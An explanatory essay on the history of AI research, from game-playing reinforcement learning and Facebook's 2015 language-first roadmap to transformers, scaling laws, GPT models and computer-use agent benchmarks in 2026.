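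Ordinary software is even harder to learn by random exploration. Suppose a task requires clicking three 100-by-30-pixel buttons in the right order on a 1,024-by-768 screen like those in Universe. A random click hits a given button about once in 262 tries, so three random clicks succeed about once in 18 million. If the agent also has to type a name, it has practically no chance of completing the task at random.

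People explore differently because they know what a button, a ladder or a key is for. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. Forty people played a simple game without instructions and finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were, and needed about 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million actions for either version, because it started with no knowledge of what the objects were.

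People took an average of 1.8 minutes to finish a larger game. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, they took 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of 120 players reached the key before the door, compared with nearly everyone in the original. With all the visual clues about objects hidden, they took 20 minutes and died about 40 times instead of three. But knowledge of what things look like explains only part of the gap between people and the program. Even when the simple game had strange textures, the program needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. People still knew how games usually work, and they probably learned more from each mistake.

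More elaborate exploration eventually helped. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. But it still learned each game separately, so it did not solve Universe's central problem, which was how to use experience from old programs in new ones.

### Whether it was a misstep

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy later called the years of reinforcement learning on games "a misstep", which he said OpenAI had shared. He had always doubted that games would lead to general AI, and wanted an agent that could do knowledge work in the real digital world, as an accountant does. But he judged his own web project to have been "way too early" as well, because an agent that presses keys at random finds too few rewards to learn from, however much computing it uses. He thought the network first needed the representations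 that pretraining provides.

His web project involved the kind of work he cared about and ran into the same trouble, so the choice of games was probably not the main mistake. His argument about order is stronger, though it benefits from hindsight, because nobody in 2016 had a language model good enough to build on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that the work came too soon but thought Atari and Universe also showed how far focused effort can get before it stalls.

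Another reply is that methods tested on games were later used to train language models. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using human preferences instead of a score. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a second network learned to predict which clip they would prefer and supplied the reward. That year OpenAI also tested proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much each update changes an agent's behaviour, on the same kinds of task. In 2022 it used both methods to train InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, to follow instructions. Q-learning had little part in this. Games were an easy way to find out which algorithms were stable, even though later systems were not built directly on the agents trained to play them.

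Agents on Universe's web tasks did better when they imitated people before learning from rewards, which hinted at the order that later worked for language models. Pretraining by next-token prediction is also imitation, but of most of the internet's text instead of a few recordings.

### Language first, then rewards

Reinforcement learning on a language model uses the same basic idea as reinforcement learning on Atari games. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word fragment, and the reward often comes only at the end, when a program checks the answer or runs the code. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two out of eight attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more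 likely, with a strength of 0.75, and those in the wrong answers less likely, with a strength of 0.25.

If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing, like an agent that never finds the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining makes this much rarer, because the model's first attempts are already sensible. R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, started from a pretrained model and received rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Its score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from about 16% to 71%.

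The need for rewards still shapes what such models are good at. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises Karpathy's view that models improve fastest at code and mathematics because a program can check the results. It is harder to score whether an email is tactful.

### Agents that use computers

In January 2025 OpenAI returned to controlling computers through the screen, mouse and keyboard with its Computer-Using Agent, which combined a pretrained vision-language model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported a score of 38.1% on OSWorld, a set of short tasks in real desktop programs, compared with a previous best of 22.0% and a human score of 72.4%. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version of the test.

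These tasks take a person about two minutes each, while the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, react to a new message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

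Scores on the long tasks have since risen quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial-credit score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores on the updated OSWorld 2.1 of 89.3% for that model, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These models probably finish a smaller share of tasks completely, as Opus 4.8 did. Brockman, who had helped build Universe, told Fortune (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could fill out forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed".

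The remaining errors differ from those of 2016. On the long tasks, agents mostly handled the controls well but forgot constraints, guessed instead of asking, and failed to check their work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) also found that agents failed more often at planning and checking than at carrying out actions. Of the 150 recorded failures Qian examined, 15.3% were caused by mistakes in the tests, not by the agents. But when *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on each stage of a task, mistakes with the mouse were still among the main causes of failure.

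Many of these agents also don't rely on pixels alone. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a test on Apple computers in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks when it could type commands and use ready-made recipes for common chores. With only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, it solved 39.2%. The recipes accounted for most of the difference, and the advantage disappeared on tasks that had no recipe. So a high computer-use score can partly reflect written instructions rather than an ability to work from the screen.

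Games are again being used to test for the kind of agent Universe was meant to produce. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI says its software changes two general settings and does not specifically target the test. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reports that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

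## Facebook's 2015 roadmap for teaching a machine through language

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), written at Facebook, set out the most explicit language-first plan of the period. It proposed a machine that would start with almost no knowledge and learn from a teacher who instructed and corrected it in words. Tomas Mikolov had previously led the work on word2vec, which learned from ordinary text. Agents in OpenAI's Universe, released a year after the roadmap, had to find out what a button was for by pressing keys at random.

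### Why language came before video

The plan required the machine to be able to communicate and to learn. However complex the tasks it could perform, it would be useless if people couldn't tell it which ones to perform or understand its results. Language would also give it access to most of what people have written down, from mathematical treatises to cookbooks. The machine also had to learn about as fast as a person with the same knowledge. For example, once it had mastered addition, it should pick up subtraction as easily as a person would.

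The goal was a general assistant. A scientist might ask it for the density of gold, which it would look up on the internet. A much harder question would be which direction is most promising for curing cancer, and where a newcomer should start. To answer, the machine would read many research articles, ask about the person's skills and available time, and perhaps do some research itself. In another example, Bob asks the machine to make sure that his elderly mother, Alice, gets an hour of exercise a day. It finds her a 15-minute yoga video. When she later says she is going out for groceries, it suggests a shop that is a 45-minute round trip on foot.

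Mikolov and colleagues decided against starting with video for practical reasons. Video requires expensive equipment and a lot of preparation, and even simple models take a long time to train on it. It is also hard to design a series of related video tasks and to define success in each. None of these reasons shows that a machine can do without perception. The three researchers conceded that their focus on language might limit skills that people gain by observing the world, since words are separate symbols and the perceived world is continuous. If this became a problem, they would send the machine images through the same channel as the text and teach it to identify shapes. They claimed only that the machine would take in and produce language, not that it would think in it.

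### The Learner, the Teacher and the Environment

The training was to take place in a simulated "kindergarten" similar to an old text adventure game. The machine being trained is called the Learner. A program called the Teacher sets tasks, gives rewards and answers questions. Another program, the Environment, simulates a small world of square cells with walls, water and objects such as pears and mugs. The Learner interacts with this world only through text, sending commands such as "I move" and reading replies such as "you moved". The Environment accepts only a few exact commands, while the Teacher uses somewhat looser English, so the Learner has to translate the Teacher's English into those commands.

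All messages travel as streams of bits, or zeros and ones. The Learner has to discover for itself that some patterns of bits form letters and that letters form words. This makes early learning harder, but because the channel has no built-in structure, it could later carry any kind of data, including messages from people, web pages and pictures.

The experimenters write the Teacher's script in advance. For each task the Teacher has a short list of acceptable responses, and it rewards only an exact match. This resembles the Blocks World, a 1971 simulation in which a program discussed and moved toy blocks. Such research failed to scale because people had to program all the knowledge by hand. Mikolov and colleagues argued that their script only had to teach the Learner how to learn, and that human users would teach it the rest.

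A reward is either 1, for success, or −1, to steer the Learner away from dead ends and harmful behaviour. The Learner's objective is to maximise its average reward over time, so quick solutions are better than slow ones. Rewards become rarer as the Learner advances, and might eventually stop.

### A lesson from instruction to reward

In one lesson, the Learner is facing a pear and the Teacher writes "pick an object". The Learner sends "I pick an object", but nothing happens because the Environment's language has no word for objects in general. The Learner then tries "I pick the apple", which also gets no response. When it sends "I pick the pear", the Environment confirms the pick and the Learner receives a reward of 1.

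Trying every known object in turn is slow, so the Teacher later introduces the command "look". When the Learner next gets the same instruction, it sends "I look", reads that there is a pear, picks it and again receives a reward of 1. Both methods earn the same reward per task, but if the Learner knows 20 objects and each is equally likely to be in front of it, guessing takes 10.5 commands on average, while looking first takes two. If a new task follows each success, looking earns about five times as much reward per command. The Learner should still remember the slow method, because looking may fail in the dark.

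Later lessons build on earlier ones. To explain "find an apple", the Teacher has the Learner move and look until an apple appears, then tells it that this is called finding an apple. After a single example, the phrase could mean moving and looking exactly twice. Examples of different lengths show that it means repeating the steps until an apple appears. Phrases would thus come to stand for small programs, so the three expected a successful Learner to automate computer programming.

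The roadmap is weakest at the very beginning. In an early lesson the Learner must send the Environment the eleven characters "@E: I move." If each character takes eight bits, random bits produce this message about once in 3 × 10²⁶ tries, far less often than random clicking hits three buttons in the right order in Universe. The plan was to reward the Learner first for repeating single characters, which random bits get right once in 256 tries, and then for repeating words. But the easy lessons help with the hard ones only if the Learner can reuse what it has learned, and Mikolov and colleagues thought no existing method could do this well enough.

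### Memory and the doubt about size

The roadmap offered conjectures about the Learner but no design for it. The most important conjecture was that the Learner needed a long-term memory for skills as well as facts. For example, a Learner that can search, pick things up, count and find its way home should be able to fetch one apple and two bananas at the first request. The Teacher could then call this "prepare breakfast", and the Learner would store the new skill under that name. Some neural networks already had an added memory, but they used it to store data rather than the procedures they had learned.

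The three also doubted that a fixed network of very large capacity was the right basis. A system can seem to have learned a rule when it has only memorised cases. If the task is to repeat a sequence of letters, a look-up table that stores every training example does well when the test contains the same sequences. But there are about 12 million possible sequences of five letters and 141 trillion of ten, so the table soon becomes impossibly large, whereas a short program that copies one letter at a time can repeat them all. Mikolov and colleagues wanted a model that could represent any such program and add new units as it needed them. They thought this growth would give the network a useful structure, and were unsure whether a huge network that lacked such a structure could develop one.

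This worry also shaped how they wanted to measure progress. Most researchers trained a system on one set of examples and tested it on another, which didn't measure how many examples it needed. They instead proposed counting how many new tasks a Learner could master in a fixed time.

The plan introduced large collections of text late, after the Learner had learned to read. The Learner could then use them to improve its grasp of words, much as word2vec did.

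### Memory networks and the bAbI tasks

Other researchers at Facebook were already giving neural networks a separate memory. Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, argued that the recurrent networks used at the time to predict words compressed their input into a memory too small to recall individual facts. Their system stored each sentence of a story separately. To answer a question, it turned the question and the sentences into vectors and picked the sentence that matched best. It then searched again using both the question and that sentence, and chose a one-word answer.

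In one story, Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. When asked where the milk is, the system first finds "Joe left the milk", then "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "office". It answered 99.9% of the hardest set of such questions correctly, compared with 29.0% for an LSTM, an improved kind of recurrent network.

The system could also answer questions about a short summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, although its training had not included words such as "Bilbo" or "Mount-Doom". It represented an unknown word by the words around it. The summary used the same sentence patterns as the training stories, so this showed only that the system could handle new names. When the researchers combined it with a system trained on a large collection of facts, it gave at least one uninformative answer, that milk tastes like milk.

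During training, the researchers had to tell the network which sentences mattered for each question. According to lecture slides from SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, this severely limited the network's uses. A 2015 version removed the requirement. According to *Deep Learning for Sentiment Analysis* (2018), that version used attention over its memory and learned by ordinary backpropagation. Attention gives every stored item a weight and combines the items in proportion to their weights. It later became central to GPT models.

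In February 2015, nine months before the roadmap, Facebook researchers including Mikolov and Joulin published a broader test, known as bAbI. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presented 20 question-answering tasks about a simulated world, each meant to test one skill. The table gives the share of correct answers on five of these tasks after 1,000 training questions for each.

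| Skill | Example | LSTM | Best memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining two facts | John is in the playground and picks up the football. Where is the football? | 20% | 100% |
| Deduction | Sheep are afraid of wolves, and Gertrude is a sheep. What is Gertrude afraid of? | 21% | 100% |
| Counting | Daniel picks up a football, drops it, and takes the milk and an apple. How many objects is he holding? | 49% | 85% |
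| Position | The triangle is to the right of the blue square, and the red square is on top of the blue square. Is the red square to the left of the triangle? | 51% | 65% |
| Finding a path | The office is south of the bedroom, and the bathroom is west of the bedroom. How do you get from the office to the bathroom? | 8% | 36% |

A model needed 95% accuracy to pass a task. The LSTM averaged 49% over all 20 tasks and passed none. The best memory network averaged 93% and passed 16, though its training data marked the relevant sentences. With 10,000 examples it could also learn to count, but it still failed on positions and paths. Weston and colleagues attributed these two failures to the network's lack of a general procedure for searching through possibilities. This explanation is simpler than the vision-first view, which the failures might seem to support because both tasks concern space.

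The researchers also released a version of the tasks with the words scrambled so that no person could read them, and expected a good learning method to do as well on it. This removed any advantage from already knowing English. A large language model depends on that advantage, because its training text includes a great deal about kitchens and footballs before it is asked about them. The researchers also warned that large amounts of real data tempt people into using simple models that never truly understand text. Large data did lead to a very simple training task, next-token prediction, but models trained this way could answer far harder questions than those in bAbI.

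The roadmap criticized bAbI because nobody taught the system through conversation and the tasks did not require it to build new skills from old ones.

### CommAI and the General AI Challenge

Facebook turned the roadmap into software called CommAI-env. InfoQ's *CommAI, a Training and Testing AI System by Facebook* reported the release in October 2016. Three months later, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) published *CommAI*, a shorter version of the plan with a stricter interface. At each step, the Learner receives one bit and sends one bit. They also wanted words to replace rewards over time, so that the Learner would improve after reading "wrong" and the correct answer.

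Their first tasks left out the apples and walls. In one, the Environment gives the Learner the description "AB and CF" and the string ABCFABAB, and the Learner must say whether the string fits the description. The right answer is "true", because the string consists only of those two pairs and uses both. Other tasks add "or" and "not", or require the Learner to produce a string of its own. The letters change every time, so memorising answers doesn't help. A Learner that reuses its skills should master each new kind of task faster.

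Baroni and colleagues conjectured that no current method could solve these tasks without an astronomical number of examples. They preferred such small puzzles to games, which they thought rewarded tricks specific to each game and required too much computing. They also criticised pooling many existing programs, as Universe had done a month earlier, because the result would be a "ragtag collection" with no clear goal.

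The roadmap had called for a public competition, and GoodAI, a company in Prague, held one in 2017. In *General AI Challenge Round One*, Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017) described the competition's aim as gradual learning, the ability to reuse old knowledge in new tasks. GoodAI adapted Facebook's software and made the task slightly easier. The code published for the challenge sent messages in bytes, so entrants' programs no longer had to work out where one character ended and the next began.

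GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports 13 submissions, eight of them working agents, and none could solve the set of tasks. Rosa (2017), GoodAI's founder, announced in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that there was no winner and that the top four efforts would share $7,000. The outcome fits Baroni and colleagues' conjecture, but eight agents are a small sample. The outcome also can't show whether the full course of lessons would have led to general AI, because no Learner could get through the warm-up. Facebook's own version was last changed in September 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, and Facebook has since archived it.

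### The doubts of Etzioni and Marcus

In August 2015, shortly before the roadmap appeared, two sceptics told MIT Technology Review why neural networks might fail at language. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said networks were good at identifying the category or word that pixels or sound represented. Conversation also needs logic and planning, and he considered the problem of understanding language "not reducible in the same way".

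The main part of this forecast was wrong. Next-token prediction is such a reduction, since the network reads a sequence and chooses a word, and it produced models that can hold a conversation. But Etzioni was right that logic and planning were the harder part. R1-Zero needed reinforcement learning on top of pretraining to do well at mathematics, and computer-using agents were still weak at planning in 2026.

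Gary Marcus mainly doubted that there would be enough annotated data, but this turned out not to matter because next-token prediction needs no annotation. He also pointed out that context can reverse the meaning of a word or sentence. Word2vec could not capture this because it gave each word a single vector. Later language models compute a new representation of a word each time it appears, based on the surrounding text.

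Marcus suggested that software would have to learn more like a toddler, who picks up language without explicit instruction. The roadmap instead proposed extensive explicit tutoring. Marcus was closer on this point, since language models learned grammar and vocabulary without a teacher, though they needed far more words than a toddler hears.

### How the assistant was built instead

Assistants based on large language models now do most of what the roadmap described. They search the web, read research papers, ask what the user wants and write programs from requests in ordinary language. Mikolov and colleagues predicted how people would use the machine much better than they predicted how it would be built. GPT models were trained first on static text at great scale, which the roadmap had left for later, and only afterwards with the instructions and rewards that the roadmap had put first.

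This order worked better partly because text contains much more to learn from. In the simulated kindergarten, the Learner usually got one reward per completed task, and the Teacher was limited to a fixed list of phrases about a small grid. A 1,000-word article gives a model about 1,000 words to predict, each with a known right answer. Articles also cover subjects as varied as breakfasts, hospitals and mathematics, without anyone having to script lessons on them.

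The doubt about fixed networks has not held up well. GPT models have a fixed size and an immense capacity, yet they can combine familiar skills to meet new requests. The underlying worry about memorization has held up better, because a good answer could still come from memory when the test material may also be in the training data, as with Karpathy's photograph.

The roadmap's requirement for continuous learning also remains relevant, because a language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. A user's correction therefore has an effect only as long as it remains in the text that the model receives. In *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton*, a report on a public discussion in Prague, Krutský (2024) notes that learning from a continuing stream of experience was still outside the mainstream. Mikolov and Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agreed that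 learning from labelled examples might be necessary in any system that learns this way.

The three expected basic intelligent machines to take years, if not decades, to become competitive with people. They concluded that it was too early to discuss whether AI would be friendly, and that there would be enough time to consider any threat to human existence. ChatGPT appeared seven years later, so "years" was the better guess. But their range was too wide to support their conclusion, since a few years would leave much less time for that discussion than several decades.

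In a 2010 paper, Baroni and Alessandro Lenci had come close to the approach that later succeeded. They proposed extracting representations of words from a body of text once and then using them for many tasks. When the paper won an award ten years later, Baroni told Facebook AI (2020) that general-purpose pretraining was now at the core of many language applications. By then he was studying the languages that neural networks develop when they communicate with each other.

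Mikolov has been less satisfied with how the field developed. Tyl (2018), in *Czech AI Celebrity Tomáš Mikolov on DV TV!*, summarises a television interview in which Mikolov said that AI was still a long way off and that researchers were perhaps doing it all wrong. He was waiting for a new idea rather than gradual improvement. About a decade after his 2012 doctorate, in an interview for TU Delft's *Uncovering the pioneering journey of Word2Vec and the state of AI science*, he recalled generating text with a neural network in 2007 and knowing at once that this was the future. But he also criticised the emphasis on brute force and the hundreds of small variations on one network design. He and his students were looking for models that could grow in complexity by themselves, as the roadmap's Learner was supposed to do.

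## How predicting text became the leading route

Mikolov's roadmap left large collections of text until late in a machine's training. Between 2014 and 2022, researchers at Google and OpenAI found that a network could learn grammar, translation and much general knowledge from text, mostly by predicting it. Few of them had set out to build general AI this way, and their early experiments were on French translation and Amazon product reviews.

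### What next-token prediction measures

In next-token prediction, a network reads the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The average cost over a text of N tokens is the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

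Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N positions. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A token adds nothing to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the lower that probability was.

In the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, and it melted," grammar would also allow "froze" or "sang" as the last word. A network that has learned only grammar and loose associations between words might give "melted" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. A network that has learned what the sun does to ice cream might give it 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, which rewards learning anything that helps predict the next word, whether it concerns spelling or physics.

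If each of the eleven words counts as one token, knowing about ice cream lowers the sentence's average loss by about half a bit per word. The effect is smaller over a whole text, because predicting most words depends on grammar and common phrases. A small fall in the loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do. A low loss alone does not show whether the network understands melting.

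### Translation in 2014

Ilya Sutskever, who had moved to Google after AlexNet, applied this kind of prediction to translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The first read an English sentence and summarised it in 8,000 numbers. The second used those numbers to predict the French translation one word at a time. That year's captioning programs had almost the same design, with an image encoder in place of the first LSTM.

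The three trained their system on 12 million pairs of sentences and scored it with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Five networks working together scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a standard system that translated phrase by phrase and 37.0 for the best system at the time. A single network scored 30.6 when given the English words in reverse order and 26 when given them in normal order. Reversing the words put the first English words close to the first French ones, which made the link between them easier to learn. The system had a vocabulary of 80,000 French words and wrote "UNK", for "unknown", in place of any other word, so the name of Ulrich Hackenberg, an Audi board member, became "Ulrich UNK".

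*A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) said the system matched the best methods that did not use neural networks. This was slightly generous, since the best of those methods had scored higher, at 37.0. But some of them had expert knowledge of translation programmed into them, while the LSTMs had learned from examples in about ten days on eight graphics cards. Google was convinced enough to start replacing its phrase-based translator with a neural one in 2016.

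### The transformer

The 8,000 numbers had to represent the whole sentence, however long it was. Researchers in Montreal and Bremen had already got around this limit in 2014 with attention, which let the translating network use every word of the original. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network built mainly from attention, with no recurrent part.

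In a transformer, each token has a vector, from which the network computes three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a token, the network compares its query with the keys of the tokens it may look at and mixes their values accordingly:

new information = Σ softmax(q · k_j / √d) v_j

The sum runs over those tokens, d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. In the ice cream sentence, the query for "it" might match the key for "cream" well. The vector for "it" then takes in information about ice cream, which helps to predict "melted". The network repeats this process in many layers, and it learns the matches by backpropagation.

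A recurrent network has to process words one at a time, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, as long as a mask hides the later words from each prediction. Graphics cards are good at this kind of parallel work. On the same English–French test, the transformer scored 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight cards. Translation researchers soon adopted it. Its main drawback is that it compares every token with every other, so doubling a text's length quadruples the number of comparisons.

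### The sentiment neuron

Two months before the transformer appeared, OpenAI published a result that mattered more for general AI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually a single character. After a month of training on four graphics cards, its loss was 1.12 bits per byte, roughly equivalent to giving the correct byte a probability of 46% every time.

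The three then tested whether the network had learned anything else. They kept its weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its 4,096 internal units to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. On one standard test it got 91.8% right, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat all earlier results.

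One unit's value was high in favourable passages and low in unfavourable ones. On a different set of film reviews, this value alone was enough to classify 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive value and let the network write, it produced favourable reviews of products such as hammocks and trousers. When they fixed it at the negative value, it mostly produced complaints. The training data did not label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but whether the customer is pleased helps to predict the next letters.

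On a large set of Yelp reviews of businesses, the network did slightly worse than a simple program that counted short word sequences. It also did badly at judging how close in meaning two descriptions of images were, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish." The researchers blamed the training text, which was all about products. The experiment probably persuaded Radford and Sutskever more than anyone else, and they went on to try a transformer and a wider range of text.

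### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

GPT-1 (short for "generative pre-trained transformer"), published in June 2018, had 117 million weights and had learned to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then trained it further on labelled examples for each of 12 tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and it beat the previous best result on nine. Four months later, Google's BERT, which learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, did better. By the end of 2019, Google was using BERT in its search engine and many language researchers had adopted pretraining.

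GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned from eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. This time OpenAI tested it zero-shot, with no extra training for each task. To get a summary, for example, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the web often write this before a short version. The results were often poor. GPT-2 scored only 5 BLEU on the English–French test, but it was surprising that it could translate at all, because OpenAI had filtered out nearly all the French pages. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, so it did not release the full version until November.

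GPT-2 was cheap to train by later standards. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Karpathy's estimate that training it cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model that matched its quality for about $73, in three hours on one machine.

#### Scaling laws

A larger model would cost far more, so OpenAI needed to know whether it would be worth the money. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. With enough data, a model with W weights had a loss of

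L(W) = (W_c / W)^0.076

where W_c is a constant. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. That is only a 5% improvement, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. But the improvement was predictable. Similar curves held for the amount of data and computing, some of them over a range of more than ten million to one. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

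Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using ten times the computing to train a model about 5.4 times as large on less than twice as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this conclusion led to very large models such as GPT-3. It was partly wrong, as DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each weight. GPT-3 had fewer than two. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, explain that the earlier method estimated the results of shorter training runs using losses from the middle of long ones, which made larger models look better than they were. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as descriptions of particular experiments, not as universal theorems. The laws also predict a model's loss and do not directly show which tasks it will be able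 to do.

#### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and learned from 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts that the increase in weights alone would lower the loss by about 30%.

The main test was whether GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For translation, the input contained pairs of English and French sentences followed by a new English sentence, whose French translation was the most likely continuation. GPT-3 scored 32.6 BLEU on the English–French test, close to what Sutskever and colleagues had achieved with a system built for translation, though about 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English. Another test uses passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. GPT-3 got 86% of these words right, compared with 68%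 for the previous best model. But when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance.

GPT-3 came close to a goal of the Facebook roadmap, a machine that learns a new task from a few examples. It did so without a teacher or a memory for new skills. Microsoft, which had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the year before, obtained an exclusive licence to the model in September 2020. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who had both worked on the scaling laws, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. DeepMind trained the language model that it later used in Flamingo.

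### ChatGPT and the position in late 2026

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was less of a scientific advance. OpenAI took a model from its GPT-3.5 series and trained it further to answer requests instead of just continuing a text, much as it had done for InstructGPT. This training made a large difference to users. In earlier tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

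ChatGPT tested whether ordinary people would want such a system, and two months after its release it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Researchers had been divided over GPT-3, but after ChatGPT the largest technology companies competed to build language models. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

Language-based systems still lead in late 2026. General systems such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 developed from text-only language models, though they now also take images as input and learn from rewards after pretraining. Quartz describes investment in world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change, as a side bet compared with the tens of billions of dollars going into language models.

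### What language models took from vision research

Language models owe much to vision research. AlexNet had shown how much a large network could gain from graphics cards. Two years later, Sutskever and colleagues spread their translation network over eight of them because a single card was too slow. The AlexNet team had also expected that scale alone would improve results, and the scaling laws later quantified that improvement for text.

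A second debt is the residual connection. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that adding layers to an image network could make it worse even on its training pictures. A network with 56 layers had more errors than one with 20. Their solution was to add each block's input to its output:

output = x + F(x)

The block then has to learn only a correction, F(x). If no correction is needed, it can learn to keep F(x) close to zero and pass x on almost unchanged. The additions also let the error signal reach the early layers during training without being weakened at every step. A 152-layer network trained with this change won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.6%.

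Every layer of a GPT model contains two such additions, one around the attention step and one around a small ordinary network. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, by Chen, Radford and colleagues, found that this arrangement made it easy to build larger transformers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and a network that deep would be very hard to train without these additions.

Vision research also gave language researchers confidence in large datasets and in reusing what a network had learned from them. When Radford and colleagues introduced the sentiment neuron, they cited image networks as one of the most successful examples of such reuse.

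Pretraining without labels was common in vision and speech in the mid-2000s. As Chen and colleagues recount, it fell out of favour when networks like AlexNet did well with labelled data alone, and then flourished in language research. BERT's missing-word task closely resembles a method originally developed for images, in which a network repairs damaged pictures. According to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), the success of scaling laws in language later inspired vision researchers to look for similar methods.

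### Why text got there first

Although vision had so much of the machinery, text was the first to produce general systems, partly because people have already selected what goes into a text. Someone might describe Karpathy's photograph by writing "A man weighs himself while Obama presses on the scale." At the usual eight bits per character, this sentence takes up 432 bits. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in vision research, has three colour values per pixel and eight bits per value, so it takes up about 1.2 million bits, nearly 2,800 times as many. Most of those bits record details such as the exact shade of each patch of wall, which make no difference to the joke.

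Compression reduces the gap but does not close it. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much of an image would remain unpredictable even for an infinitely large model. Their figures imply about 9,750 bits for a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail. A network trained to predict images is scored on all this detail, though only a small part of the total matters to people.

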